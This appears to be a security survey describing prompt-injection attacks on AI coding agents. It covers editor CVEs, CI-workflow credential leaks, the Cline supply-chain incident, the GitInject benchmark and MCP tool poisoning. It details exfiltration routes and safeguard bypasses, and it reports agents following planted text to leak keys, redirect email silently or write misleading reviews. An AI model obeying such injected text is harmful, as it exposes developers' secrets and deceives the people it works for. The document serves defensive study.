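The blog's researcher had Copilot open the calculator, a common harmless demonstration, and then connect the machine to a remote server that could control it. The researcher also warned that malware could copy the planted text into the developer's other projects and spread when colleagues downloaded them. Microsoft received the report on 29 June 2025, replied that it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix in August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and the independent researcher Ari Marzouk found the same flaw separately.

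The flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54135, involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server can be a program on the developer's own machine, and Cursor kept the command that starts each server in a configuration file. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) reports that Cursor immediately ran the command in any new entry. In a demonstration by the security firm Aim Labs, a developer had connected Cursor to Slack and asked for a summary of recent messages. An attacker's message in a public channel caused the agent to propose a new entry in the file. Cursor saved the proposed edit to disk before the developer responded to it, so the command ran even if the developer rejected the edit.

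The entry in GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, describes a different gap, in which Cursor asked for approval before editing an existing file of this type but not before creating one. Projects without the file were therefore exposed. In both accounts, the command runs without the developer's consent, though they may describe different routes to that result.

Cursor's developers merged a patch on 8 July 2025, a day after Aim Labs reported the flaw. Abu says version 1.3 fixed it, but GCVE lists every version before 1.3.9 as vulnerable. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 9.8 because it assumed an easier attack. According to GCVE's entry for the Cursor flaw and MITRE's entry for the Copilot flaw, CISA had no record in August 2025 of anyone exploiting either.

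### Network commands that needed no approval

Claude Code asked for approval before running most commands, but its developers had exempted a list they considered safe. Embrace The Red's researcher found the list in the program's code and asked Claude which entries an attacker could misuse. Claude identified four network diagnostic tools.

These tools look harmless because they only check whether another computer exists or responds. To do so, they use the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. A domain's owner can run the server that handles lookups for names within it, and can therefore see every name looked up there. If an agent puts a secret into one of these names, the lookup sends the secret to the domain's owner.

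In the demonstration, text in a source file made Claude Code read a key from the project's configuration and send it out this way, without showing the developer an approval prompt. Claude refused the researcher's direct attempts, and the attack worked only after the researcher disguised what the command would read. The model's training therefore made the attack harder, but it was not a substitute for an approval prompt.

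The researcher reported the leak to Anthropic on 26 May 2025 and proposed removing the four tools from the list. Anthropic had a fix by 6 June. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of safe commands and lists it as CVE-2025-55284. Anthropic later forced old versions to update, so the original flaw should not affect any current user.

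### IDEsaster

The flaws in Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were all in features that their vendors had designed for AI agents. In December 2025, Marzouk's study IDEsaster showed that older parts of the editor could be just as dangerous. The title refers to the integrated development environment (IDE), an editor that also builds and tests programs. Every product that Marzouk tested was vulnerable. The study reported more than 30 flaws in editors with AI assistants, and 24 of the flaws had CVE numbers at publication.

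In each attack that The Hacker News (2025) describes, planted text first takes control of the model. The agent then makes a tool call that the product approves automatically, such as writing a file. The file triggers an ordinary feature of the editor, and that feature leaks data or runs the attacker's program.

One of these features checks for mistakes in files written in JSON, a common format for settings and data. A JSON file can give the web address of a schema, which describes the fields the file should contain, and the editor downloads the schema to check the file against it. In Marzouk's attack, the agent collected private data and wrote it into a schema address on the attacker's server. When the editor tried to download the schema, it sent the data to that server. The agent needed permission only to write a file. Tom's Hardware reports that VS Code, the JetBrains editors and Zed all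 behaved this way, and that a preview of the proposed change did not stop the leak.

Restricting the agent's own network access would not have prevented this, because the editor made the connection. The case also shows that Willison's lethal trifecta is hard to assess from a list of the agent's tools, since an agent with no tool for sending data out may still be able to send it through the software around it.

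Other attacks in the study went as far as running programs. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54130* describes one in Cursor, which created an editor settings file without asking. Such settings can affect which programs the editor runs. Vulners' *CVE-2025-61590* describes a flaw involving workspace files instead, which save settings for several folders at once.

Marzouk's central finding is that long-standing editor features became dangerous once an agent could trigger them. When only the developer changed a project's settings, an editor could reasonably act on each change immediately. An agent makes the same changes with the developer's authority, but it may be responding to text written by a stranger. A vendor that adds an assistant to an existing editor therefore has to re-examine every feature that reacts to a file. This is a large task, especially for companies such as the maker of Cursor, which built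 their products on VS Code and did not write most of those features.

The total of more than 30 flaws probably overstates the number of distinct problems, since similar flaws recur across products, and is better evidence of how widely the products share a design. Every attack also depends on a successful injection, so the flaws do not show how often an attacker would succeed against a particular model.

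Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, keeps its records in a hidden folder inside each project. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports Manifold Security's finding that a project can compromise an agent if it arrives with that folder already inside, for example in a compressed file from a colleague. Downloading the project through Git is safe. Claude Code, Cursor and Goose had patches when Manifold published, but the attack still worked on Codex and three other agents, and another method still worked on Claude Code.

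### How well the patches have held

The vendors have released fixes for the flaws in Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, but researchers soon found similar flaws in the same products.

| Original flaw | Product and route | First fix | Later flaw of a similar kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773 | Copilot, approval setting | August 2025 | CVE-2025-64660, with a fix by late November 2025 |
| CVE-2025-54135 | Cursor, MCP configuration | Version 1.3.9 | CVE-2025-59944, with a fix in version 1.7 |
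| CVE-2025-54130 | Cursor, editor settings | Version 1.3.9 | CVE-2025-61590, in versions up to 1.6 |
| CVE-2025-55284 | Claude Code, network commands | Version 1.0.4 | CVE-2026-54316, with a fix in version 2.1.163 |

Marzouk reported bypassing Microsoft's August fix for Copilot in a post of 27 November 2025, which the vulnerability tracker Intruder reproduces. Microsoft had released another fix by then.

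A later flaw in Cursor let an agent change a protected configuration file by capitalising its name differently. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* explains that Cursor checked for the file's exact name, but many computers treat names that differ only in capitalisation as the same file. Cursor's separate command-line agent had the same weakness, and according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025), a fix existed but had not reached users by 3 October 2025. In 2026 Rapid7 listed another Cursor flaw, fixed in version 3.0, that let an agent write files outside its sandbox.

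A later leak in Claude Code used an approved website instead of an approved command. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), Claude Code did not need permission to fetch pages from Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models, even files in an attacker's own account. Hugging Face counts how often each file is downloaded, so an agent following injected instructions could encode private data in its choice of downloads, and the attacker could read the data from the counts.

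Like the fixes for the data thefts that Willison listed, most of these first patches closed one route but left the model open to injection. An attacker then had to find a neighbouring file or another approved destination. Installing updates promptly is still worthwhile because each closes a publicly known route, but a fully updated assistant probably still has unreported ones.

### A repository that looked clean

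In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN, which pays researchers to find flaws in AI systems, demonstrated an attack that leaves a vendor much less to patch. For *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) built a public repository that looked like an ordinary software project. The attack began when a developer asked Claude Code to get the project running.

1. Claude Code read the setup notes and installed the packages that the project required.
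2. It tried to start the program, which stopped with an error message. The message explained that the user first had to run an initialisation command.
3. Claude Code ran that command, as it would after any routine error. The command started a script, which looked up a setting in a DNS record and ran the reply as a command.
4. The reply connected the machine to the attacker's server and gave the attacker a command line with the developer's permissions.

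The developer's terminal showed only two lines, which suggested that the setup had worked. The attacker could now read any credentials available in that session and install a backdoor to return later.

The harmful command was stored in a DNS record and never in the repository, so neither a reviewer nor a scanner could find it there, and the attacker could replace it at any time by editing the record. A careful reviewer could still have noticed the script that ran it, because running whatever a remote server returns is a well-known danger sign. Hall and Engelbrecht's conclusion that every file would pass review is therefore too strong, and so, perhaps, is the claim repeated in SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* that the repository contains no malicious code.

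A person who followed the setup notes by hand would also have run the initialisation command. The demonstration is partly an old attack, the malicious software project, with an agent in the developer's place. The agent makes the attack easier because it treats the error as another setup step without consulting the developer, who might have questioned the command. It is debatable whether Claude Code made a mistake, since a user who asks an agent to get a project running has more or less asked it to follow the project's instructions.

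Hall and Engelbrecht do not report a success rate, a CVE number or a patch. They recommend that agents show developers what a setup command will do, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts download. This would help, though the agent would have to run exactly the content it had shown, because the attacker can change the DNS record before the command runs.

### Approval prompts and trust dialogs

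Coding tools rely on the developer's judgement at two points. When developers open an unfamiliar project, they choose in a dialog whether to trust the folder. Later, they use approval prompts to allow or reject individual actions, such as running a command.

The trust dialog exists because some configuration files can start programs as soon as a tool loads them. Until the developer trusts the folder, the tool restricts its riskier features. VS Code, for instance, limits what Copilot's agent can do there, according to Hermes Codex's *CVE-2025-53773*. But the dialog appears when the developer knows least about the project. Many people open a project to find out whether it is any good, and if they refuse to trust it, they lose the assistant that could help them read it, so most will probably trust it.

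Antunovic writes in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that a developer's one-time approval in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI applies to every future session, and that all three vendors declined to change this. The approval can therefore extend to files that arrive after the developer has agreed.

Planted text can also avoid the trust warning. The Hacker News (2026) notes that certain configuration files trigger this warning in Claude Code but instructions in a README do not. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack in which Claude Code and Codex ran an attacker's program after a user asked them only to assess an outside library's code.

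Approval prompts are meant to catch harmful actions regardless of what the model has read. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested Copilot Chat with several models and found that even the most resistant, Claude Sonnet 4, could be tricked reliably. According to The Stack, he concluded that better models might eventually allow fewer confirmations, but that users still had to watch what the model did.

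Developers find it hard to keep watching an agent closely. Nearly all of its tool calls are harmless, so a developer who has approved dozens of test runs has little reason to study the next approval prompt. Karliner adds that developers tend to trust a computer's recommendations without enough scrutiny, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The approval prompt may also lack the information needed to spot an attack. In the 0DIN attack, a developer in manual mode would have seen a request to initialise the project, which is what the error message had recommended.

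Few of the flaws that researchers disclosed in 2025 resulted from developers approving actions carelessly. Copilot could turn off its own approval prompts, Cursor ran the command before the developer answered, and Claude Code did not ask before using its network tools. Even an attentive developer could not have rejected these actions in time. An approval prompt works only if it appears before the action takes effect and covers every way to get the same result, including through the editor.

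Vendors have good reason to show fewer approval prompts, since people read them more carefully when they are rare. Claude Code's list of safe commands served that purpose, and so does its auto mode. But each exemption removes a check, and the network leak came from an exemption that looked safe. A sandbox avoids part of this trade-off because it limits what a command can reach even after the developer has approved it.

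## Attacks on agents that run unattended on repositories

Many projects also run coding agents on a code-hosting platform's servers, where nobody is present to answer approval prompts. These agents start automatically when a stranger submits something, and they hold credentials that belong to the whole project.

### Agents in CI workflows

A continuous integration (CI) workflow is an automated job that a code-hosting platform runs when code or issues change. On GitHub, a file in the repository lists the job's steps and the events that start it, such as a new pull request or a new issue (a bug report or request). GitHub starts a temporary machine called a runner, copies the project onto it and carries out the steps. The steps used to be scripts that compiled and tested the code the same way every time.

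Maintainers who receive more issues and pull requests than they can handle now use the same workflows to start agents. One agent may triage each new issue by reading and labeling it, while another reviews the code in each pull request. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply ready-made components for this, called actions. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action.

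An agent that runs unattended on a repository usually has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. On a public project, anyone with a GitHub account can write the issues that the agent reads. The runner has an access token for the repository and often other secrets, such as the API key for the model. The agent also posts public comments, so it can send data out even if it has no other access to the network.

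GitHub can require a maintainer to approve each run that an outsider triggers. The maintainer can block an attack by refusing the run, but approval doesn't limit what the agent does once it starts. Requiring approval also brings back much of the work that the workflow was supposed to save.

### Keys leaked through issues and comments

In December 2025, Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, written for the security company Aikido, showed that an issue filed on a repository could make an unattended agent publish its own credentials. Aikido tested the triage workflow for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The workflow inserted the title and text of each issue directly into the model's prompt. On a private copy of the repository with test credentials, Aikido submitted an issue about a broken login button that also contained instructions for the agent. The agent followed them and wrote its model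 key and repository token into the text of the issue, which anyone could have read on a public project.

The workflow blocked an older attack by keeping the shell from running any of the issue's text as a command, but the model still received that text as part of its prompt. Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report. Daelman writes that at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same kind of workflow. But Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, had confirmed a working attack on only some of the workflows it found.

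Claude Code Action and Codex Action normally run only when the person who triggers them has write access to the repository. Maintainers who want an agent to triage issues from strangers have to turn this check off. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger a Claude workflow without the check could almost always obtain a privileged token, even when the agent fetched the issue itself instead of receiving it in the prompt. Daelman's advice to keep untrusted text out of prompts is therefore not enough on its own. The advice to give the agent fewer tools applies more broadly, because it limits what an injected agent can do wherever the text came from.

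In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, a similar attack on agents from three vendors. Guan worked on it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* gives the results and the vendors' responses.

| Agent | Where the text was | What the agent did | Vendor's response | Bounty |
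|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Ran commands and reported credentials as a security finding or log entry | Rated the flaw critical and blocked one command | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Revealed its full model key | Added warnings to the model's instructions | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Leaked credentials despite extra protections | Called it a known architectural limitation | $500 |

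The attacks on the Anthropic and Google agents began as soon as the workflow ran. For Copilot, a person first had to assign the issue to the agent, but that person could not see the instructions because they were in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display. GitHub had also filtered the agent's environment, scanned for secrets and put the agent behind a network firewall. Guan describes getting past all three protections in an account that ThreatCluster reproduces.

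Guan thought Anthropic and Google had treated only the symptoms. Anthropic blocked a single command, so the attack should still work in principle with different text, although Guan did not attempt a full bypass. Google added warnings but left the agent with the same tools. None of the three companies issued a CVE or a public advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

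Guan thinks the cause is architectural, because vendors put powerful tools and secrets in the same environment that processes strangers' text. The injected text is "not a bug; it is context that the agent is designed to process." Guan is right about the text, but the agent's access to tools and secrets is easier to change than "architectural" suggests. Guan's own remedy is to give a review agent only the tools it needs to read code and post comments.

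### The Cline incident

Aikido and Guan's attacks were demonstrations, but in February 2026 an outsider published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, after the project's triage workflow had exposed its publishing credentials. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the incident to a workflow that the project added on 21 December 2025. The workflow ran Claude Code Action on every new issue, regardless of who had opened it, and let the model run shell commands, so instructions in an issue's title could lead the model to run commands on the runner.

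The triage workflow could read the code and edit issues, but it could not change the code or publish a release. However, GitHub lets the workflows in a repository share a cache, which stores files so that jobs don't have to download them again. Cline's nightly release workflow used the same cache and held the credentials for publishing new versions. Anyone who controlled the triage workflow could leave altered files in the cache, and the release workflow would later load and run them.

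The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act on the report until Khan made it public on 9 February, and then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong access token for npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. Cline checked its work on npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

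On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was an extra step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The security firm StepSecurity estimated that users downloaded the compromised version roughly 4,000 times before then, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline then audited all its releases since December and found no other unauthorised version.

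The post-mortem does not give the date of the theft or identify an issue that carried the injection. Khan found signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, so prompt injection was probably the first step, but this is not documented. The neglected report and the wrong token, both ordinary failures, then gave the outsider the opportunity. The package was harmless only because its publisher chose a harmless program.

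Cline has since removed its triage agents. It also removed caching from every workflow that handles publishing credentials and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. In its post-mortem, Cline compares giving a model shell access in such a workflow to giving shell access to every GitHub user.

### Flaws in the vendors' own products

Cline's maintainers had chosen a dangerous configuration, but researchers in 2026 also found flaws in the vendors' own software. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes one that Pillar Security named TrustIssues. Google's triage workflow ran Gemini CLI in a mode that approves every tool call automatically, and the workflow's settings listed the few commands the agent was allowed to use. Gemini CLI did not enforce the list in that mode, so a prompt injection could make the agent run any command.

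On the Gemini CLI repository, an attacker could have used this to take over the project.

1. An issue would make the triage agent run the attacker's commands.
2. The agent would read the repository's access token from the disk. The workflow's authors had kept the token out of the agent's environment, but an earlier step had saved a copy when it fetched the project.
3. This token could not change the code, but it could start other workflows. The attacker would start one that had permission to change the code and steal its token too.
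4. With the second token, the attacker could alter the program that Google distributes to its users.

Pillar confirmed the credential leak on another live Google repository and reproduced the full sequence on copies in its own organisation, where it relaxed the instructions Google had given the model. The demonstration therefore shows what a successful injection could achieve, but not how often one would succeed. Pillar reported the flaw on 16 April 2026, and Google disabled the workflow in several repositories the next day. At least eight other Google repositories used the same workflow, and other projects had picked up the pattern from Google's published examples.

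Google released fixed versions on 24 April. Its advisory, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), gives the maximum severity of 10.0 and also covers a second flaw. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it, so a pull request could add a settings file that ran the attacker's code.

MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-12537, came out two months after the advisory and describes only this second flaw. The flaw is not strictly a prompt injection, because the attacker's code runs before the sandbox starts, regardless of how the model would have interpreted the file. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists a score of 10.0 under CVSS version 4 and 7.8 under version 3, so either score alone could mislead a reader about the flaw's severity. CISA had no record of anyone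 exploiting it when the entry appeared.

The April fix for TrustIssues did not protect Google's own triage workflows. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *A WIF Of Fresh Access* that Gemini CLI now enforced the list of permitted commands only under a new setting name. The workflows still used the old name, so Gemini CLI found no list and allowed every command. An attacker could have stolen a credentials file and used it to gain wide control over a Google Cloud project. Google said this project was a sandbox for issue triage, but its official setup script created the same excessive permission for other organisations that used it. Pillar reported the problem on 11 June, and Google made its first fixes within a week and confirmed the repair on 14 August.

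Before discovering that the list of permitted tools was being ignored, Lisichkin tried to steal the credentials with only the two tools on it. The model printed about 900 characters of a token more than 3,000 characters long and then lost its place. This is only one researcher's attempt, but it suggests that enforcing the list in the harness makes theft considerably harder.

Anthropic's Claude Code Action had similar problems. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a flaw that could have let an outsider compromise repositories using the Claude Code workflow, including Anthropic's own, by opening a single issue. Anthropic fixed the central flaw within four days of RyotaK's report in January, according to The Hacker News (2026), and made further changes through the spring. It rated the severity of the problems 7.8. RyotaK notes that attackers had exploited variants of the misconfigurations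 before the article appeared in June. Microsoft (2026) found that the action removed secrets from the environment of shell commands but did not protect its file-reading tool in the same way. Similarly, Google's workflow had kept a token out of the agent's environment but left a copy on disk.

CVE-2026-54316, the Claude Code leak through Hugging Face download counts, is also more serious in a CI workflow than in an editor. According to its OSV database entry, the severity is only 6.0 (medium), and an attacker must first get text into the context window. Anyone can do that on a public repository where an agent reads every issue. The approved website was also exempt from the operator's list of permitted tools, which an unattended agent depends on because it has nobody to ask for permission. Researchers at Novee Security found the flaw while testing coding agents on the vendors' own repositories.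 eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic issued several patches during the disclosure before assigning the CVE. Standard installations of Claude Code have since received the fix automatically, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594*.

### Rule files from strangers

These disclosures show that particular attacks worked, but they are hard to compare because each researcher chose a different target and method. GitInject, which Isbarov and colleagues first published in June 2026 and later revised, makes comparison easier. It creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow and submits an issue or pull request with planted text. It then checks the outcome and deletes the repository.

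The team tested eleven attacks on five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow, so there were 23 combinations. Fifteen succeeded on at least one model, and every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack. The team ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result.

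The most consequential attacks used rule files. When a pull request arrives, the workflow usually copies the project onto the runner with the proposed changes applied. If the contributor has added a CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md file, the harness loads it as standing instructions when the agent starts. Claude Code Action also contains an instruction to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. The model therefore receives a stranger's rules with the same authority as the owner's before anyone has accepted the contribution, and it cannot distinguish between them.

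A pull request's description reaches the model as part of the task, with less authority than an instruction file such as GEMINI.md, and recent models often refuse to follow instructions in it. In one test, an instruction telling Google's agent to reveal its model key succeeded every time when it was in GEMINI.md, but failed in all five runs on each of three Gemini models when it was in the description.

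Another attack manipulated the agent's judgement without requiring a tool. The pull request added a security module with a flaw that let an attacker work out a secret value by measuring how long the module took to check it. In an ordinary review, Claude reported the flaw. When the pull request also included a CLAUDE.md that put such checks outside the scope of the review, Claude described them as handled appropriately. A permission rule could not have prevented this, because the only harm was a missing warning.

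Isbarov and colleagues tested nine models in all.

| Model | Attacks that worked from a description or issue | Attacks that worked from a rule file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
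| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Seven models followed both rule-file attacks, which gave the team fourteen cases for comparing a rule file with a description. In ten cases, the attack worked only from the rule file. In the other four, it also worked from the description. Two of those four involved GPT-4o mini, and the two Gemini Flash models accounted for one each.

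Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the attacks in both descriptions and rule files, so a model can resist an attack even when its harness trusts a stranger's rule file. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the test, refused every attack in a description and followed both in a rule file. Training a model to distrust descriptions evidently does not always carry over to rule files. Each model faced only two rule-file attacks, too few to establish whether newer models are generally safer.

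The wording of the attacks seems to have mattered little. The team had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every paraphrase worked when placed in the rule file, and none worked when placed in the description. The same two attacks also worked from rule files in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, using workflows the team wrote for those platforms. But on Hugging Face, the attack that stole a token also worked from the description every time, and the one that manipulated a review worked from there once in five runs. The team suspects that the Hugging Face agent did not separate the two sources of text, but did not test this.

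One attack succeeded on all four providers' agents without asking for anything forbidden. The attacker submits a pull request with a very long description, which keeps the agent working while the project's owner pays for the model. A run in which Claude complied cost $1.11, and one in which it refused still cost $0.32. The team projects that a hundred such pull requests would cost the owner between $32 and $111, a fairly small expense, though the attacker would pay nothing.

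Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. When an attack fails in all n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval that the team used (the Wilson interval) is

upper limit = z² ÷ (n + z²)

Here z is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence. With n = 5, the upper limit is 43.4%, so an attack that failed five times might still work in two attempts out of five. An attack that succeeded five times might have a true rate as low as 56.6%. It would take 73 failures in a row to bring the upper limit below 5%. This uncertainty matters because an attacker can open another issue after a failure. The difference between rule files and descriptions is better supported than either rate, since the two intervals do not overlap even in a single pair of tests.

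### Where simulations went wrong

Researchers often measure prompt injection in simulations, where a program imitates the tools and returns invented results. Isbarov and colleagues adapted their attacks to three such benchmarks and compared the predictions with results from live GitHub workflows. The comparison covered 69 combinations of attack, model and task. In the live runs, 14 attacks succeeded and 55 failed.

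| Benchmark | Real successes it missed (of 14) | Real failures it predicted as successes (of 55) | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did, but only because they predicted that every attack would fail. Overall accuracy is misleading when most attacks fail.

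The benchmarks missed attacks that worked on real runners mainly because their simulated machines lacked things that exist on a real one. On GitHub, the step that copies the project can save an access token to disk. In the simulation, the model followed the planted text and looked for the token but found nothing, so the benchmark recorded a failed attack. AgentDojo also predicted successes that the real sandbox and network restrictions prevented.

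Platform rules can also stop an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team used to suggest possible attacks, proposed one in which a failing test would make a repair agent replace a published release. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because when a contribution comes from someone else's copy of the project, GitHub leaves out information that the workflow needs. The team dropped the attack from its results.

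The miss rates are only weak evidence against the benchmarks. None of the three was built to imitate a CI runner, and six of the tasks GitInject chose depended on details that exist only on a live runner. A different mix of tasks would have produced a smaller gap, and a simulation that included those details might have too. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust claims that a CI agent is safe when the only evidence is a general benchmark.

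### What the countermeasures cost

The team also tested workflow changes that do not rely on the model recognising an attack. They used the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, along with five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation.

| Countermeasure | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
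| Do not save the repository token to disk | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Delete Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 |
| Run only for trusted contributors | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| Combine the token, tool and Markdown measures | 4 | 2 |
| Add the trusted-contributor rule to that combination | 3 | 0 |

The first measure takes one line in the workflow file and had no downside in these tests, so every project should probably adopt it, with or without an agent. It would also have removed the saved token that Lisichkin's attack depended on. But it protects only that token. The attack on Google's model key still worked because the key was in the memory of a running program.

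Restricting the agent's tools stopped all credential thefts but not manipulated reviews, and it left the agent unable to complete one task that needed shell access. Deleting Markdown files, the format of most rule files, stopped every rule-file attack but not the two attacks that used descriptions to steal a token or manipulate a review. It also prevents the agent from reviewing legitimate changes to documentation. With these measures combined, only the description attack that manipulates a review and the attack that runs up costs still worked.

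Running the agent only for trusted contributors was bound to stop all nine attacks, because they all came from outsiders. With this restriction, an open-source project that accepts contributions from strangers couldn't use the agent on the pull requests that most need review. The restriction also doesn't protect against a malicious rule file that a maintainer has already accepted.

By the team's measure, preventing the agent from merging code stopped none of the attacks, because the agent could still leak a token or write a misleading review. The restriction does require a person to decide whether to merge, but that person may rely on the agent's review, and a review that omits a flaw looks the same as a review of sound code.

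The table covers only five tasks, and each lost point represents one task, so the measured losses in performance are rough. Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the token, tool and Markdown measures for projects that want fully automatic reviews of outside contributions. They warn that deleting Markdown files will become a less complete defense over time. Gemini CLI already loads custom commands from another file format, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The team did not test whether an attacker could use these. A safer rule would exclude every file that configures the agent from unaccepted contributions, but vendors decide which files do this and can add more with each release.

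## Attacks through tool servers, connected services and skills

Each service a developer connects to an agent gives it more to act on and exposes it to more text written by outsiders. A coding agent might have access to an error tracker, a code-hosting account and a customer database, and outsiders can often write to all three. Developers also install tools and instructions that other people have published.

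### The two kinds of text a server supplies

A developer connects an agent to a service through MCP by adding an MCP server to the harness's settings. The server is a program that passes requests and replies between the agent and the service. It can run on the developer's machine or a remote one, and it often holds a token for the developer's account.

When the connection opens, the harness requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, the inputs it accepts and a description in ordinary language. A server for a code-hosting site might offer one tool that lists issues and another that opens pull requests. The model needs these descriptions to choose a tool and fill in its inputs, so they normally enter the context window before the user's first request.

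The other kind of text arrives during a task, when the server returns the result of a tool call.

Instructions can hide in a tool's description or in the results it returns. Whoever develops or runs the server writes the descriptions, and a malicious one can affect every task in a session. Results contain whatever the service stores, including text from people unconnected to the server. When an agent requests an issue, a legitimate server returns the whole issue, including any instructions a stranger put in it, so a security review of the server's code would not reveal the attack.

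### Poisoned tool descriptions

In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* showed that a tool's description alone could make an agent give away a developer's keys. The company, which sells security software for agents, called this tool poisoning. It built an MCP server with one tool, which added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the agent to read two private files and copy their contents into an extra input field. One file held the settings for the developer's other MCP servers, often including their passwords, and the other held a key for logging in to remote machines.

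Invariant Labs connected this server to Cursor and asked the agent to add two numbers. The agent read both files and sent them to the server with the numbers. The tool call itself carried the stolen data, so the agent needed no other way to send it out. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed a simplified request to add two numbers and left out the key, even when the user expanded it.

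A second experiment used two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a hostile one with a tool for adding numbers. The addition tool's description included false rules for the email tool. When the user asked Cursor to email a particular person, the agent sent the message to the attacker instead, without mentioning the change. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The attacker's tool never has to run, so a log of the tools an agent used may list only trusted ones.

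A server can also offer harmless tool descriptions until the user approves it and then change them, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. In a 2026 article, Microsoft security researchers described how this might affect a finance department. The department's agent uses an outside server to check suppliers' bank details. An update adds hidden instructions to the tool's description without changing its name or visible summary. The next time an analyst asks about a supplier, the agent collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and includes a summary of them in its request to the server, but the analyst still gets a normal answer.

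Microsoft says that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of business agents in 2026, but it identifies no victim, and the finance department seems to be an illustration. Invariant Labs tested only one coding agent, with models from early 2025, and gave no success rates. Its experiments show that the attack is possible but give little indication of how often it would work now.

Invariant Labs recommends that clients (the programs that connect to MCP servers, such as Cursor) show users the full tool descriptions and store a hash of each one. A hash is a short value computed from a text, and it changes if the text does, so the client could detect a rug pull and ask for approval again. The hash wouldn't help with a description that was hostile from the start, which somebody would have to catch by reading it carefully before approving it.

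### A public issue and private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) describes the attack on GitHub's MCP server that Willison used as an example of prompt injection. The researchers set up a test account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pacman game, where anyone could file an issue. They filed one asking for more information about the game's author, then had Claude 4 Opus, a new model at the time, look through the open issues.

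The model read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the public one, disclosing the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary. GitHub's server worked correctly throughout. It returned the issue when the owner's agent requested it and, also at the agent's request, opened the pull request with the owner's token.

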